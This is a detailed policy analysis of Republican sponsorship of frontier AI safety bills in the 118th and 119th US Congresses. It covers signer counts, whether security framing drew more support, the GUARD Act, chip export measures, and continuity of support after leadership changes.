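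Two other Republican-backed bills narrowly fail the test. The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which Banks leads with Maggie Hassan, would offer prizes for research on how models work and how to make them harder to attack, but it does not provide for testing particular models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, from Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, is mainly a trade measure. It would identify foreign groups that copy American models by querying them heavily, so that the government could consider export restrictions.

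Steptoe's selective list covers only the 119th Congress, so the table is more likely to be missing bills from the 118th. The list's status column is also too coarse to show committee action. H.R. 9363 was still listed as "Introduced" more than five weeks after the Science Committee approved it, so some Senate bills marked "Introduced" in the main table could have advanced further.

### Counts for each chamber

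In the 119th Congress, ten House bills had a named Republican. In the order of the table, they had 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 2 and 3 such names, for a total of 17 signatures. Jay Obernolte signed four bills, and Scott Franklin and Nathaniel Moran signed two each, so five of the signatures are repeats and 12 distinct Republicans signed. The 12 signers are equivalent to 5.5 percent of the 220 House seats the party won in the 2024 election.

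The other rows use the same method. Republicans won 222 House seats in 2022. They held 49 Senate seats in the 118th Congress and 53 in the 119th. Deaths, resignations and special elections changed some of these numbers, but not enough to matter here.

| Congress and chamber | Bills with a named Republican | Republican signatures | Distinct Republicans | Share of the party's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
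| 118th Senate | 7 | 15 | 10 | 20.4% of 49 |
| 118th House | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2.3% of 222 |
| 119th Senate | 7 | 13 | 7 | 13.2% of 53 |
| 119th House | 10 | 17 | 12 | 5.5% of 220 |

Over both Congresses, 29 Republicans (13 senators and 16 representatives) signed bills a total of 51 times. In the current Congress, 19 of the party's 273 members, or about 7 percent, have signed at least one bill.

The Senate shares are much higher partly because the Senate is smaller. Each chamber had 14 of the 28 bills, but the House had more than four times as many Republicans, so a typical Senate Republican was far more likely to lead a bill or be asked to join one.

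All these figures are minimums. At least four signatures came from Republicans the trackers counted but did not name, on S. 3312, H.R. 4704, H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9363. If none of them were already counted for that chamber and Congress, adding one name per bill would raise the share to 22.4 percent in the 118th Senate, 3.2 percent in the 118th House and 5.9 percent in the 119th House. Other Republicans may also be missing. American Action Forum lists four cosponsors for the American Leadership in AI Act, and Obernolte is the only Republican among them identified here. The READ AI Models Act may also have a Republican cosponsor, since DLA Piper called it bipartisan, but the bill has no row in the table because no Republican is named.

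The Senate figure for the 119th Congress depends heavily on the borderline cases. Adding Britt, Lankford and Scott would raise it from seven senators to ten, or 19 percent, close to the figure for the previous Congress. Adding Pfluger and Huizenga would raise the House figure less, from 5.5 to 6.4 percent.

### How concentrated the signatures are

Marsha Blackburn and Obernolte signed six bills each, and Young signed four. Together they account for 16 of the 51 signatures, or 31 percent. Shelley Moore Capito signed three. Seven Republicans signed two bills each: senators Thune, Risch, Budd, Wicker and Hawley, and representatives Franklin and Nathaniel Moran. The other 18, or 62 percent of everyone in the table, signed one each.

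Blackburn and Obernolte each signed six bills. Blackburn cosponsored all of hers, and each had at least one other Republican on it, so without her the number of bills with Republican support would still be 28. Obernolte sponsored four of his bills and was the only named Republican on three of the six. Without him, the number of House bills in the table would fall from 14 to 11, and the number of House signatures from 23 to 17. The House record therefore depends more on a single member than the Senate record does.

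Of the 28 bills, thirteen had one named Republican supporter and nine had two. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 and the AI Security and Innovation Act had the most, with four each.

### Committees and states

Seven of the 13 senators sat on the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. They were Thune, Wicker, Capito, Blackburn, Young, Budd and Jerry Moran, and they account for 20 of the 28 Senate signatures. The other six include Hawley and two committee chairs in the 119th Congress, Chuck Grassley of Judiciary and Jim Risch of Foreign Relations.

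In the House, at least seven of the 16 sat on at least one of the two committees most involved. Obernolte, Lucas, Babin and Franklin were on the Science Committee, and Obernolte, Houchin, Latta and Crenshaw were on Energy and Commerce. Obernolte also chaired the Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). LaHood and Moolenaar came from the intelligence and China committees.

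Babin and Lucas each signed one bill, and each bill went through the Science Committee while its signer was chairman. Cruz, who chaired Senate Commerce, and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired House Energy and Commerce, signed none. BGR Group described both as active on AI, Cruz through his SANDBOX Act and Guthrie through work on energy and permits for data centers.

The 29 Republicans came from 20 states. Texas and Indiana had the most, with three each. The Texans were Representatives Babin, Crenshaw and Nathaniel Moran, and the Indianans were Senators Young and Banks and Representative Houchin. Both of South Dakota's senators, Thune and Rounds, also signed. All 13 senators represented states that Donald Trump carried in 2024. Seven of the 16 representatives came from California, New York, Colorado, Illinois or Michigan, each of which had two Democratic senators.

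### How typical the signers are

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at the news outlet NOTUS, used public statements and bills to classify members of Congress as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Mathur found enough material to classify 118 Republicans. Nearly 70 percent of them (roughly 80) were positive and less than 15 percent (no more than 17) were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and less than 15 percent positive.

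By those figures, Republicans who publicly favor more restrictions are a small minority, as are the Republicans in the table. The two groups are not the same, since a Republican who was enthusiastic about AI could easily sign a voluntary bill such as Young and Blackburn's. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed said there should be no regulation at all, though some came close. Representative Tom McClintock of California wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

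Mathur acknowledged that the classification was subjective. Sponsoring a measure for stronger safeguards was itself a reason to call a member critical, so the groups aren't independent evidence of why someone signed a safety bill. Mathur also emailed all the members and adjusted the groups after hearing back, moving about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive about AI rather than mixed.

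The survey also left out more than half of the Republicans in Congress, because Mathur could not find enough material on them. Those members may have had weaker views than the 118, or said less in public. The survey was early as well, since only 10 of the 19 Republicans who have signed a bill in the 119th Congress had done so by mid-June. Babin, Banks, Franklin, Houchin, Hurd, Latta, Luna, Mann and Nathaniel Moran signed their first one later.

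NOTUS reported that all 12 Republicans on the House's 2024 AI task force backed its 85 recommendations, according to Don Beyer, a member. By comparison, no House bill in the table has more than four named Republicans.

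## Whether security-framed bills drew more Republican support

Frontier AI safety bills argued mainly on national security grounds did not draw more Republican signatures than the others. The eight security bills had a median of one Republican signature, while bills about innovation and technical standards had a median of two. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what a sponsor would have hoped for if they chose security language to win over Republicans.

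### The coding rule

To keep the comparison fair, this section classifies bills without regard to who sponsored them. It uses three texts: the bill's title, its purpose clause (including any findings), and its sponsors' launch statement. If at least two give the same main reason for the bill, that reason determines its class. If no two share a main reason, or if they give several reasons equal weight, the bill is classed as mixed. Where a bill has no purpose clause, the harm that its main provision addresses takes the clause's place.

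| Class | Main reason given | Bills, with Republican signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Foreign governments, terrorists or others could use AI, or steal it, to attack the country | Romney's review bill, S.5616 (2); laboratory theft bills, H.R. 3919 (2) and S. 3202 (1); AI and biosecurity bills, H.R. 4704 (3) and S. 2399 (1); public health strategy bill, S. 2346 (1); risk-sharing bills, H.R. 9914 (1) and S. 5105 (1) |
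| Innovation and standards | The country needs better ways to develop, measure or adopt AI | Future of AI Innovation Acts, 2024 (4) and 2026 (2); TEST AI Acts, 2023 (3) and 2025 (2); VET AI Acts, 2024 (1) and 2025 (2); AI Advancement and Reliability Act (3); American Leadership in AI Act (1) |
| Public safety and accountability | AI systems could do harm, or AI companies need watching | Whistleblower bills, S. 1792 (3) and H.R. 3460 (1); FRONTIER Act (3); AI Kill Switch Act (2); nuclear launch bill (1); incident and flaw reporting bills, H.R. 9720 (1), H.R. 9333 (1) and H.R. 9477 (1); Foundation Model Transparency Act (1) |
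| Mixed | Two or more of these reasons, with similar weight | AI Security and Innovation Act (5); Thune–Klobuchar act, S.3312 (4); Hawley's testing bill, S.2938 (2) |

The counts include three Republicans whom trackers tallied but did not name. The official text of S.3312 identifies a fourth unnamed cosponsor as Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming. Including her, the record has 52 named signatures from 30 Republicans.

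The word "security" in a bill's title isn't enough to classify it, because the word often means computer security. The two flaw-reporting bills with "Security Enhancement" in their names would help experts track weaknesses in software, so they belong with the public safety and accountability bills.

Outside supporters' descriptions don't count either. When Romney's bill came out, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation announced it under the title *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. MacKenzie said it would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of AI models, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Romney and his colleagues had not presented the bill that way.

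The rule for classifying bills can be applied without knowing who sponsored them, but this report classified the bills after listing their sponsors. For several minor bills, the classification rests on little more than the title and the main provision. The comparison therefore needs to be checked with the doubtful bills placed in more than one class.

### Romney's and Hawley's bills under the rule

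The findings in S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, show a security focus more clearly than its title, which could belong to a bill about business or defense. Three of the five findings in the Senate text mention national security, and one cites warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence community and others that AI could help people develop weapons. None mentions jobs or civil liberties.

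Senator Angus King's office said in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) that federal oversight would protect national security interests against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Maggie Hassan's office announced the same bill under a headline about "extreme AI risks". The bill's findings and list of threats put it in the security class, though Hassan's headline alone might suggest public safety.

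Hawley's S.2938 is harder to classify. Its title mentions only "risk evaluation". The opening clause of the U.S. Senate text lists risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties, and labor and other markets. National security comes first, but nothing in the clause gives it more weight than the other four.

The launch statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office also gave several reasons for S.2938, and Blumenthal's remarks in it did not mention national security, so the bill's framing is mixed.

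Romney's security-framed bill and Hawley's bill are useful to compare because both would require federal review of models above the same computing threshold. Each eventually had two Republican sponsors. Romney's had both when he introduced it, while Hawley was the only Republican on his until Marsha Blackburn joined almost six months later. Republicans made up two of the five sponsors of Romney's bill and two of the three sponsors of Hawley's. Neither bill is known to have advanced in committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* records no action on Romney's after its introduction.

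### Results for each class

The eight security-framed bills had 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, and 3 Republican signers, for a median of 1. The Republican share of all signers can be calculated for only 17 of the 28 bills, because the other 11 lack a full party count.

| Class | Bills | Median Republican signatures | Republican share of signers | Bills approved in committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 8 | 1 | 48% (6 bills) | 0 |
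| Innovation and standards | 8 | 2 | 38% (3 bills) | 3 |
| Public safety and accountability | 9 | 1 | 34% (5 bills) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 4 | 61% (3 bills) | 2 |

The results differ across the three measures. Security bills had a higher Republican share than innovation bills but fewer Republican names, and none is known to have got through committee. The mixed class did best on all three measures, but it has only three bills, so its results reflect those particular bills more than the effect of mixing reasons. John Thune, then a senior member of the Senate Republican leadership, led one of them, and the committee chairman supported another.

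The comparison includes only bills that at least one Republican signed, 28 in all. It can therefore show whether security language was associated with having a second or third Republican, but not whether such language helps to win the first. A fuller test would include the frontier bills that no Republican signed. If few of those used security arguments, security language would look more useful than it does here.

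### Moving the hard cases

Several bills could reasonably be classified differently. The biosecurity and public health bills deal with weapons but assign the work to health officials, so they might belong under public safety. The nuclear launch bill concerns national defense, but it addresses the risk of a machine acting without human orders rather than a threat from an enemy. The two risk-sharing bills have "Adversarial Threats" in their names, but they would also let laboratories agree to withhold a dangerous model regardless of who threatened to misuse it. Among the mixed bills, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would have the government test for national security risks, which is an argument for moving it into the security class.

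The table shows the median number of Republicans after each change.

| Change | Security | Innovation and standards | Public safety and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep only Romney's bill and the two theft bills in the security class, and move the rest to public safety | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Add S.2938, H.R. 9363 and the nuclear bill to the security class | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Count each pair of companion bills as one | 2 | 2 | 1 |
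| Remove the bill with the most signers, the AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | 2 | 1 |

None of these changes shows more Republican support for security bills than for the others. Merging companion bills makes support equal, because three of the four pairs are security bills. For example, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar signed the House bill on protecting laboratories from theft, and Todd Young led the Senate version, so the merged bill has three Republicans. Sponsors of security bills seem to have been better at finding partners in the other chamber, which the main comparison doesn't show because it counts companion bills separately.

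Merging companion bills and moving only H.R. 9363 into the security class raises that class's median to 2.5, slightly above the innovation median of 2. This result depends on one bill with five Republicans, and moving S.2938 as well returns the security median to 2.

The Republican shares are less stable. Only two of the AI Kill Switch Act's 13 signers in October 2026 were Republicans. Representative Ted Lieu's office had announced the act as a bill for AI systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", so it counts as a public safety bill. Without it, the Republican share for public safety bills rises from 34 to 50 percent, slightly above the share for security bills. The apparent advantage of security bills therefore comes entirely from Democrats signing this one bill.

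### Other explanations

Stricter bills don't seem to have drawn fewer Republican signatures, at least once a bill had a first Republican. Nine of the 28 bills would require AI companies to submit to testing, disclose information, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or keep an off switch. The other 19 would fund studies, set up voluntary programs or set rules for the government itself. The nine binding bills had a median of two Republicans, and the rest had a median of one.

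It may still matter in committee. The committees approved only one binding bill, Thune and Klobuchar's, compared with six of the other 19.

Of the nine bills that would bind companies, only Romney's is framed around security. The other security bills would have agencies write advice or plans, or would make it easier for companies to cooperate. If security language made Republicans more willing to accept duties on American companies, Romney's bill should have drawn more Republican sponsors than the other binding bills. It had two, the same as their median. This is a poor test because it relies on a single bill introduced 15 days before the end of a Congress, but no better test is available in the record.

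Late introduction probably held down the security figures. Like Romney's bill, the two risk-sharing bills came late. They were introduced in July 2026 and had little time to attract cosponsors. Comparing bills within each Congress removes part of the problem, because some innovation bills were also introduced late. Innovation bills had the higher median in both Congresses, at three versus 1.5 for security bills in the 118th and two versus one in the 119th.

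A committee chair's support made a larger difference. Chairs sponsored or cosponsored three bills that their own committees handled: the first Future of AI Innovation Act, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and H.R. 9363. These bills had four, three and five Republican sponsors and cosponsors, respectively, and all three got through committee. The other 25 bills had a median of one, and committees are known to have approved only four of them.

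None of the security bills had the backing of a chair whose committee could report legislation. Moolenaar led the House's select committee on China, but that committee cannot do so. The lack of such backing explains much of why the security bills stalled. It explains less of the gap in signatures, since the innovation bills still have a median of two after the two backed by chairs are removed. It is also unclear how much a chair's support helps a bill, because a chair may sign one that was already likely to pass.

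Pairing Democrats with Republicans affects the party shares most of all. Nine of the 17 bills with full party counts had equal numbers from each party, and five of those nine were security bills. The Republican share is 50 percent for any such bill, whether it has one member from each party or three, as the FRONTIER Act does. The 48 percent share for security bills therefore mostly reflects this pairing and can't show that Republicans favored them more than other bills.

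On some bills, sponsors clearly did not join in bipartisan pairs. Blackburn joined Hawley's bill without a new Democrat, which raised the Republican share of its sponsors from half to two-thirds, and no Republicans joined alongside the Democrats who signed on to the AI Kill Switch Act in October 2026.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley's GUARD Act (S. 3062) shows that a bill with strict rules can attract more Republicans without a national security argument. It would ban AI companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which imitate a friendship or romance with the user. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit sexual content from minors or produce it for them. The bill deals with how a product treats its users, so it is not a frontier AI safety bill under this report's test.

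Hawley introduced the act on October 28, 2025, a month after S.2938. Richard Blumenthal was again his main Democratic partner. By December 10, five Republicans and seven Democrats were sponsoring it, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), published by Hawley's office. The Republicans were Hawley, Katie Britt of Alabama, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah.

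Cotton, Lankford and Lee all said they supported the bill to protect children. Cotton wanted companies to check users' ages, Lankford said the bill would set "firm safety standards", and Lee compared chatbots to online predators. Cotton did not rely on security arguments for this bill, even though he has also led measures on AI chips and synthetic DNA, where those arguments are more common.

The version of the Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) reported on May 11 adds two more Republicans, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Blackburn. That makes seven Republicans among 20 signers, more than on any of the 28 frontier bills. Of the seven, only Hawley and Blackburn are named signers of any frontier bill. The count excludes Chuck Grassley, whom the record labels a sponsor because he reported the bill for the Judiciary Committee.

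The same record dates all 20 names to the act's introduction in October 2025, which overstates first-day support. Hawley's December statement lists only four original cosponsors. Britt was the only Republican among them, and most of the Republicans joined later.

The GUARD Act had more than three times as many Republican signers as the typical security-framed frontier bill. Republicans still made up a smaller share of its signers, 35 percent compared with 48 percent for the security-framed bills, because it also drew many more Democrats.

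Unlike Senator Josh Hawley's testing bill, the GUARD Act also got a committee vote. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed teens to self-harm* gives the vote as 22–0. Hawley told the channel that the industry had run a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against the bill. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the vote.

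Hawley's reputation and contacts can't explain the difference between the two bills, because he sponsored both with the same main Democratic partner. Committee assignment might explain part of it, since the GUARD Act went to Judiciary, where Hawley and Blumenthal both sat, while S.2938 went to Commerce, where neither did. The nature of the harm probably matters too. Senators considering the GUARD Act could hear from families about specific deaths, whereas S.2938 was mostly about finding out what advanced models might do.

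The GUARD Act shows that at least seven Republican senators would sign on to a bill with criminal penalties for AI companies, so a general dislike of regulating the industry can't fully explain the short sponsor lists on frontier bills. The Act's success doesn't prove that a child safety argument would help a frontier bill, because Hawley couldn't easily present a test for nerve agents as a way to protect teenagers from chatbots.

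### Chip export bills

Republicans have readily led security-framed AI bills when the burden falls mainly on business with China. The section of Steptoe's February 2026 tracker on restrictions for AI companies includes seven measures aimed at China or other foreign adversaries, counting companion bills as one. These measures cover chips, investment, technology transfers and the government's use of foreign AI. Republicans led six of the seven.

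The GAIN AI Act (H.R. 5885 and S. 3150) is the best known of the chip measures. To get a license to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern, companies would have to certify that American buyers had priority. American AI developers would gain because they could buy chips that might otherwise have gone to China, but chipmakers could lose or have to delay foreign sales.

Republicans led both versions, Moolenaar in the House and Jim Banks of Indiana in the Senate. Both also signed on to security-framed frontier bills, but neither bill would impose a duty on American AI developers.

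The GAIN AI Act also shows the limits of a security argument, even with Republican leadership in both chambers. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, but the final law left it out. The standalone bills had not moved beyond introduction by February 2026, according to Steptoe.

Another chip bill got through a House committee. It would require certain chips to carry a mechanism for checking their location, so that officials could tell if a buyer had diverted them to China. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race", Roll Call reported in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. As with the frontier bills, a chairman's support coincided with progress in committee.

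Democrats also make the security argument. Gregory Meeks of New York led the RESTRICT Act, the only one of the seven measures without a Republican lead. It would prohibit most sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern. At a January 2026 hearing, Meeks said the Trump administration was giving up American advantages by allowing some chip exports to China. His security argument criticized a Republican president, which gave Republicans a reason not to support the bill.

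A resolution on American AI leadership drew two sponsors from each party. Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons introduced it, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania as cosponsors, according to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*. The resolution praised efforts to keep advanced chips from China and called for giving priority to American companies. Although it used security language and imposed no duties on anyone, it drew only two Republicans, the same number as Romney's bill.

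### Ha's study of AI bills in Congress

Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has studied a much larger set of bills. Ha described the set in an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann (2025) on *Making AI policy*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center think tank. It contains 204 AI bills introduced between 2021 and 2024, 113 in the House and 91 in the Senate, drawn from a Brennan Center for Justice collection and Congress.gov. Democrats sponsored about 70 percent, which leaves roughly 60 bills with Republican sponsors.

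Ha used topic modeling, a computer method that groups texts by the words they tend to share, without using the words' meanings. If "patient", "treatment" and "hospital" often appear together, the method groups the bills that use them, and a researcher then names the group based on those words. Ha chose five groups and named them technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and healthcare. There was no separate group for catastrophic risk or national security.

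Within these groups, Republicans leaned more toward national security, defense and reducing risk, and Democrats toward education and public welfare. This is the best evidence that security language appeals to Republicans, because it comes from bills Republicans chose to write. But Ha's study looks at sponsors and doesn't count how many Republicans joined a bill, so it can't show that a Democrat who adopts a security argument will attract more of them.

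Ha also measured the tone of each bill with a dictionary of positive and negative words. Democratic bills were more positive about AI than Republican ones. Ha suggested that this might reflect the urban voters whom many Democrats represent, but did not test the idea.

Ha acknowledged that the method has limits. It used summaries of 50 to 100 words instead of full bills, so it could miss important provisions. Naming the groups required judgment, and scoring tone with a dictionary can give the wrong result. For instance, a bill to "reduce the threat of cyberattacks" contains more alarming words than a bill to buy hacking tools, although the first might be more hopeful. The study also covers every kind of AI bill and ends in 2024, before 17 of the 28 frontier bills existed.

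Ha advised legislators to combine similar proposals and look for shared priorities. Because most bills presented AI as an opportunity, Ha thought a positive and inclusive argument could attract wider support from both parties. This fits the slightly higher Republican counts on innovation bills, but the study did not test this by comparing tone with the number of cosponsors.

The other guest, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado, offered evidence from state legislatures. Parinandi and colleagues studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and how legislators voted on them. Democrats were more likely to support consumer protection bills, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern. Votes are firmer evidence than signatures, but a consumer protection bill about hiring software is different from a rule on weapons risks. The study also predates most of the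 debate over frontier AI, since its data end just as ChatGPT appeared.

### Arguments for and against security language

Sponsors who want their AI bills included in the next National Defense Authorization Act have good reason to focus them on security, an incentive that sponsor counts don't measure. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analyzed 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defense acts and applied to national security.

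A security framing gives sponsors an answer to the charge that they are holding American companies back. Senator Angus King's office said in a statement that Romney's bill would protect the country while keeping its AI industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries". A review of new models then looks like protection for the industry as well as a burden on it. Securing model weights is the clearest example, since theft by China would harm both the company and its government.

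The defense acts are less useful as a precedent for regulating private laboratories. They pass every year for reasons that have little to do with AI, and provisions on military use of AI do not require commercial developers to do anything. The GAIN AI Act was removed from the 2026 version, which suggests that a provision is more likely to be removed if it affects what American technology companies can sell.

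Republicans also use security language to argue for fewer rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan said American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead in AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke of an arms race with China during work on a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, cited the race in calling for more coal power.

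Ted Cruz is perhaps the best example. As a subcommittee chairman in 2016, he warned that letting China and other governments lead in AI could have "grave implications for national security". He has accepted the security argument for a decade without signing on to any of the 28 frontier bills. The argument may have made him more open to a deal, since in 2026 he discussed a power to block dangerous models. But a Republican who believes AI matters to national security can just as easily want to speed up American companies as to inspect them.

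Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that the story of a race was "used to unlock" other policies, from overriding state laws to building infrastructure faster. He argued that each should be judged on its own merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that talk of a race had become so common that it was losing its effect; if he is right, another bill with "dominance" in its title won't stand out.

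Security arguments can also narrow what a bill does. The review office in Romney's bill could not have required a test for the misalignment that MacKenzie hoped the bill would guard against. Hawley gave broader reasons for his bill, which allowed him to include deception and loss of control, apparently without losing Republican sponsors.

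## Whether Republican support lasted after changes of leadership

Of the 16 Republicans known to have signed a frontier AI safety bill in the 118th Congress, five signed another in the 119th. Three had left Congress. The other eight stayed but are not known to have signed again, though none is known to have turned against the bills they had backed. Republican support continued mainly through new signers, with 14 Republicans signing for the first time in the 119th, 11 of them in the House.

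### The changes of leadership

In October 2023, eight House Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Kevin McCarthy as Speaker, and Mike Johnson replaced him three weeks later. While McCarthy was Speaker, Ken Buck, Dan Crenshaw and Marcus Molinaro had signed on to bills about nuclear launch and biological weapons. After Johnson took over, Jay Obernolte and Frank Lucas signed on to bills about voluntary testing and incident reporting. None of the four bills is known to have passed the House, so the change of Speaker made no visible difference.

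Leadership changed much more in January 2025. Republicans took control of the Senate, which Democrats had held by 51 seats to 49 before the 2024 election, according to NPR's *Republicans will control the U.S. Senate* (2024). John Thune became majority leader, Ted Cruz replaced Maria Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Donald Trump returned to the White House. Republicans kept the House, and Johnson remained Speaker.

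Democrats then won both chambers on November 3, 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54, and that the AP estimated they would hold about 255 House seats. The new majorities take over in January 2027, so it is too early to know how this will affect Republican signers.

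### What became of the first signers

Republican support can last if a member keeps sponsoring frontier AI safety bills or if a bill returns with new Republican sponsors. The table tracks individual members.

| Republican | Signed in the 118th | Signed in the 119th | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | TEST AI, Future of AI Innovation | Both again, plus whistleblower and mandatory testing bills | Continued, with stricter bills |
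| Obernolte | Testing center, voluntary incident reporting | Whistleblower bill, two testing center bills, FRONTIER Act | Continued, with stricter bills |
| Young | Future of AI Innovation | The same, plus VET AI and laboratory theft | Continued, now as a sponsor |
| Risch | TEST AI | TEST AI | Continued |
| Capito | Thune–Klobuchar act, VET AI | VET AI | Continued, with a voluntary bill only |
| Thune | Thune–Klobuchar act, TEST AI | None known | Negotiated a new bill |
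| Wicker | Thune–Klobuchar act, Future of AI Innovation | None known | Signed a resolution on AI leadership |
| Rounds | Future of AI Innovation | None known | Silent |
| Lummis | Thune–Klobuchar act | None known | Silent |
| Jerry Moran | Romney's review bill | None known | Silent |
| Budd | Biosecurity study, public health strategy | None confirmed | May have reintroduced the strategy bill |
| Crenshaw | Biosecurity study | None known | Silent |
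| Lucas | Testing center | None known | No longer committee chairman |
| Romney, Buck, Molinaro | Review bill; nuclear launch; biosecurity study | – | Left Congress |

"Silent" means only that the member's name is not on any known bill. Romney retired, Buck resigned and Molinaro lost his seat, so their departures are not evidence of the party's view of AI.

The eight who stayed but did not sign again are harder to judge because most of them had no reintroduced bill to sign. Only Thune, Wicker and Rounds had signed a bill that later returned under the same name without their support. Obernolte's new testing center bill closely resembled the one Lucas had signed, and it has one Republican cosponsor, whose name does not appear in bill trackers. If that cosponsor is Lucas, six of the 13 Republicans who stayed have signed again.

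Wicker did put his name to the November 2025 resolution on American AI leadership from Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, according to BillTrack50. It had two Republican sponsors when they announced it and now has three. The resolution puts no duties on anyone, so it shows a continuing interest in AI but not in regulating it.

Three Republican supporters departed, and none is confirmed to have changed position. However, members who have second thoughts rarely need to withdraw from a bill, because they can simply not sign it again in the next Congress. The record could therefore easily be missing a few quiet reversals, which makes the absence of public ones weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems.

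### Romney's bill without Romney

No version of Romney's bill is known to exist in the 119th Congress, and his departure does not fully explain why. Four of its five sponsors and cosponsors remained in the Senate: Jerry Moran, Jack Reed, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. Any of them could have reintroduced it, and Moran, the only Republican among them, was the obvious choice to lead it in a Republican Senate.

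Moran could also have supported Josh Hawley's testing bill instead, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Senate Hearing 119-284* (2026) lists Moran as a member. By June 2026, Marsha Blackburn was the only committee member who had joined the bill. Thune, Wicker and Todd Young, who had all signed bills in the previous Congress, were also on the committee.

Romney's bill would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office" in the Commerce Department. In 2025 the department removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute, a change that Axios attributed to the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth. Reintroducing the bill would have meant asking the department to set up a safety office while it was playing down safety. That is a plausible reason for Moran's silence, but he is not known to have given one. He may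 also have disliked Hawley's bill itself, for example because it covered a wide range of risks beyond national security.

### Thune as majority leader

Thune put his name on two bills in the 118th Congress and none in the 119th, when he was majority leader. A majority leader has reason to sponsor few bills, since his name on one can look like a promise of floor time. However, Chuck Schumer was majority leader when he cosponsored the first Future of AI Innovation Act, whose final Senate text lists him among its nine names.

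Thune also remained interested. Aides told Roll Call in September 2026 that the bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar built on the one they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. His position had become stricter, since the new proposal would have let the government block unsafe models. A count of sponsors would wrongly suggest that his support had faded, because his name was no longer on any bill.

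Thune's public support for the bill was lukewarm. He called it the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get any traction, although as majority leader he had more influence over that than anyone. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote in that work period. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, even though industry warnings about the technology were leading the news.

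### Young and Obernolte

Young has been the steadiest Republican supporter in the Senate. His work with Cantwell dates back to a 2020 law that created a national advisory committee on AI, and some of the Future of AI Innovation Act came from that committee's recommendations, according to Young's office. Their partnership has lasted through two changes of president.

Republican support lasted partly because the bill changed to suit each administration. Young's office said that the 2026 version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding" of the testing center. Much of the bill also has little to do with safety. It would create research testbeds and prize competitions and widen access to federal data, which gave Young something to promote whatever the administration's position on AI safety.

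Obernolte's position changed more than Young's. In 2024 he sponsored a voluntary testing center, and in 2025 he supported the moratorium on state AI laws, which Bullock described as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft. Bullock presented it as a compromise in which Obernolte, a longtime advocate of overriding state laws, accepted real federal duties in return. His FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, added emergency orders.

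Obernolte seems to have kept the same view of state laws while coming to favor stricter federal ones. His language also shifted a little. When he released the draft, he spoke of protecting Americans from "emerging risks", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). By late July he was talking about "catastrophic risk".

### Which bills came back

| Bill in the 118th | What followed in the 119th | Republicans, 118th and 119th |
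|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young reintroduced it in place of Cantwell and renamed the testing center | 4, then 2 |
| TEST AI Act | Luján reintroduced it | 3, then 2 |
| VET AI Act | Hickenlooper reintroduced it | 1, then 2 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Obernolte introduced a similar bill with more money and stronger protection for companies' information | 3, then 5 |
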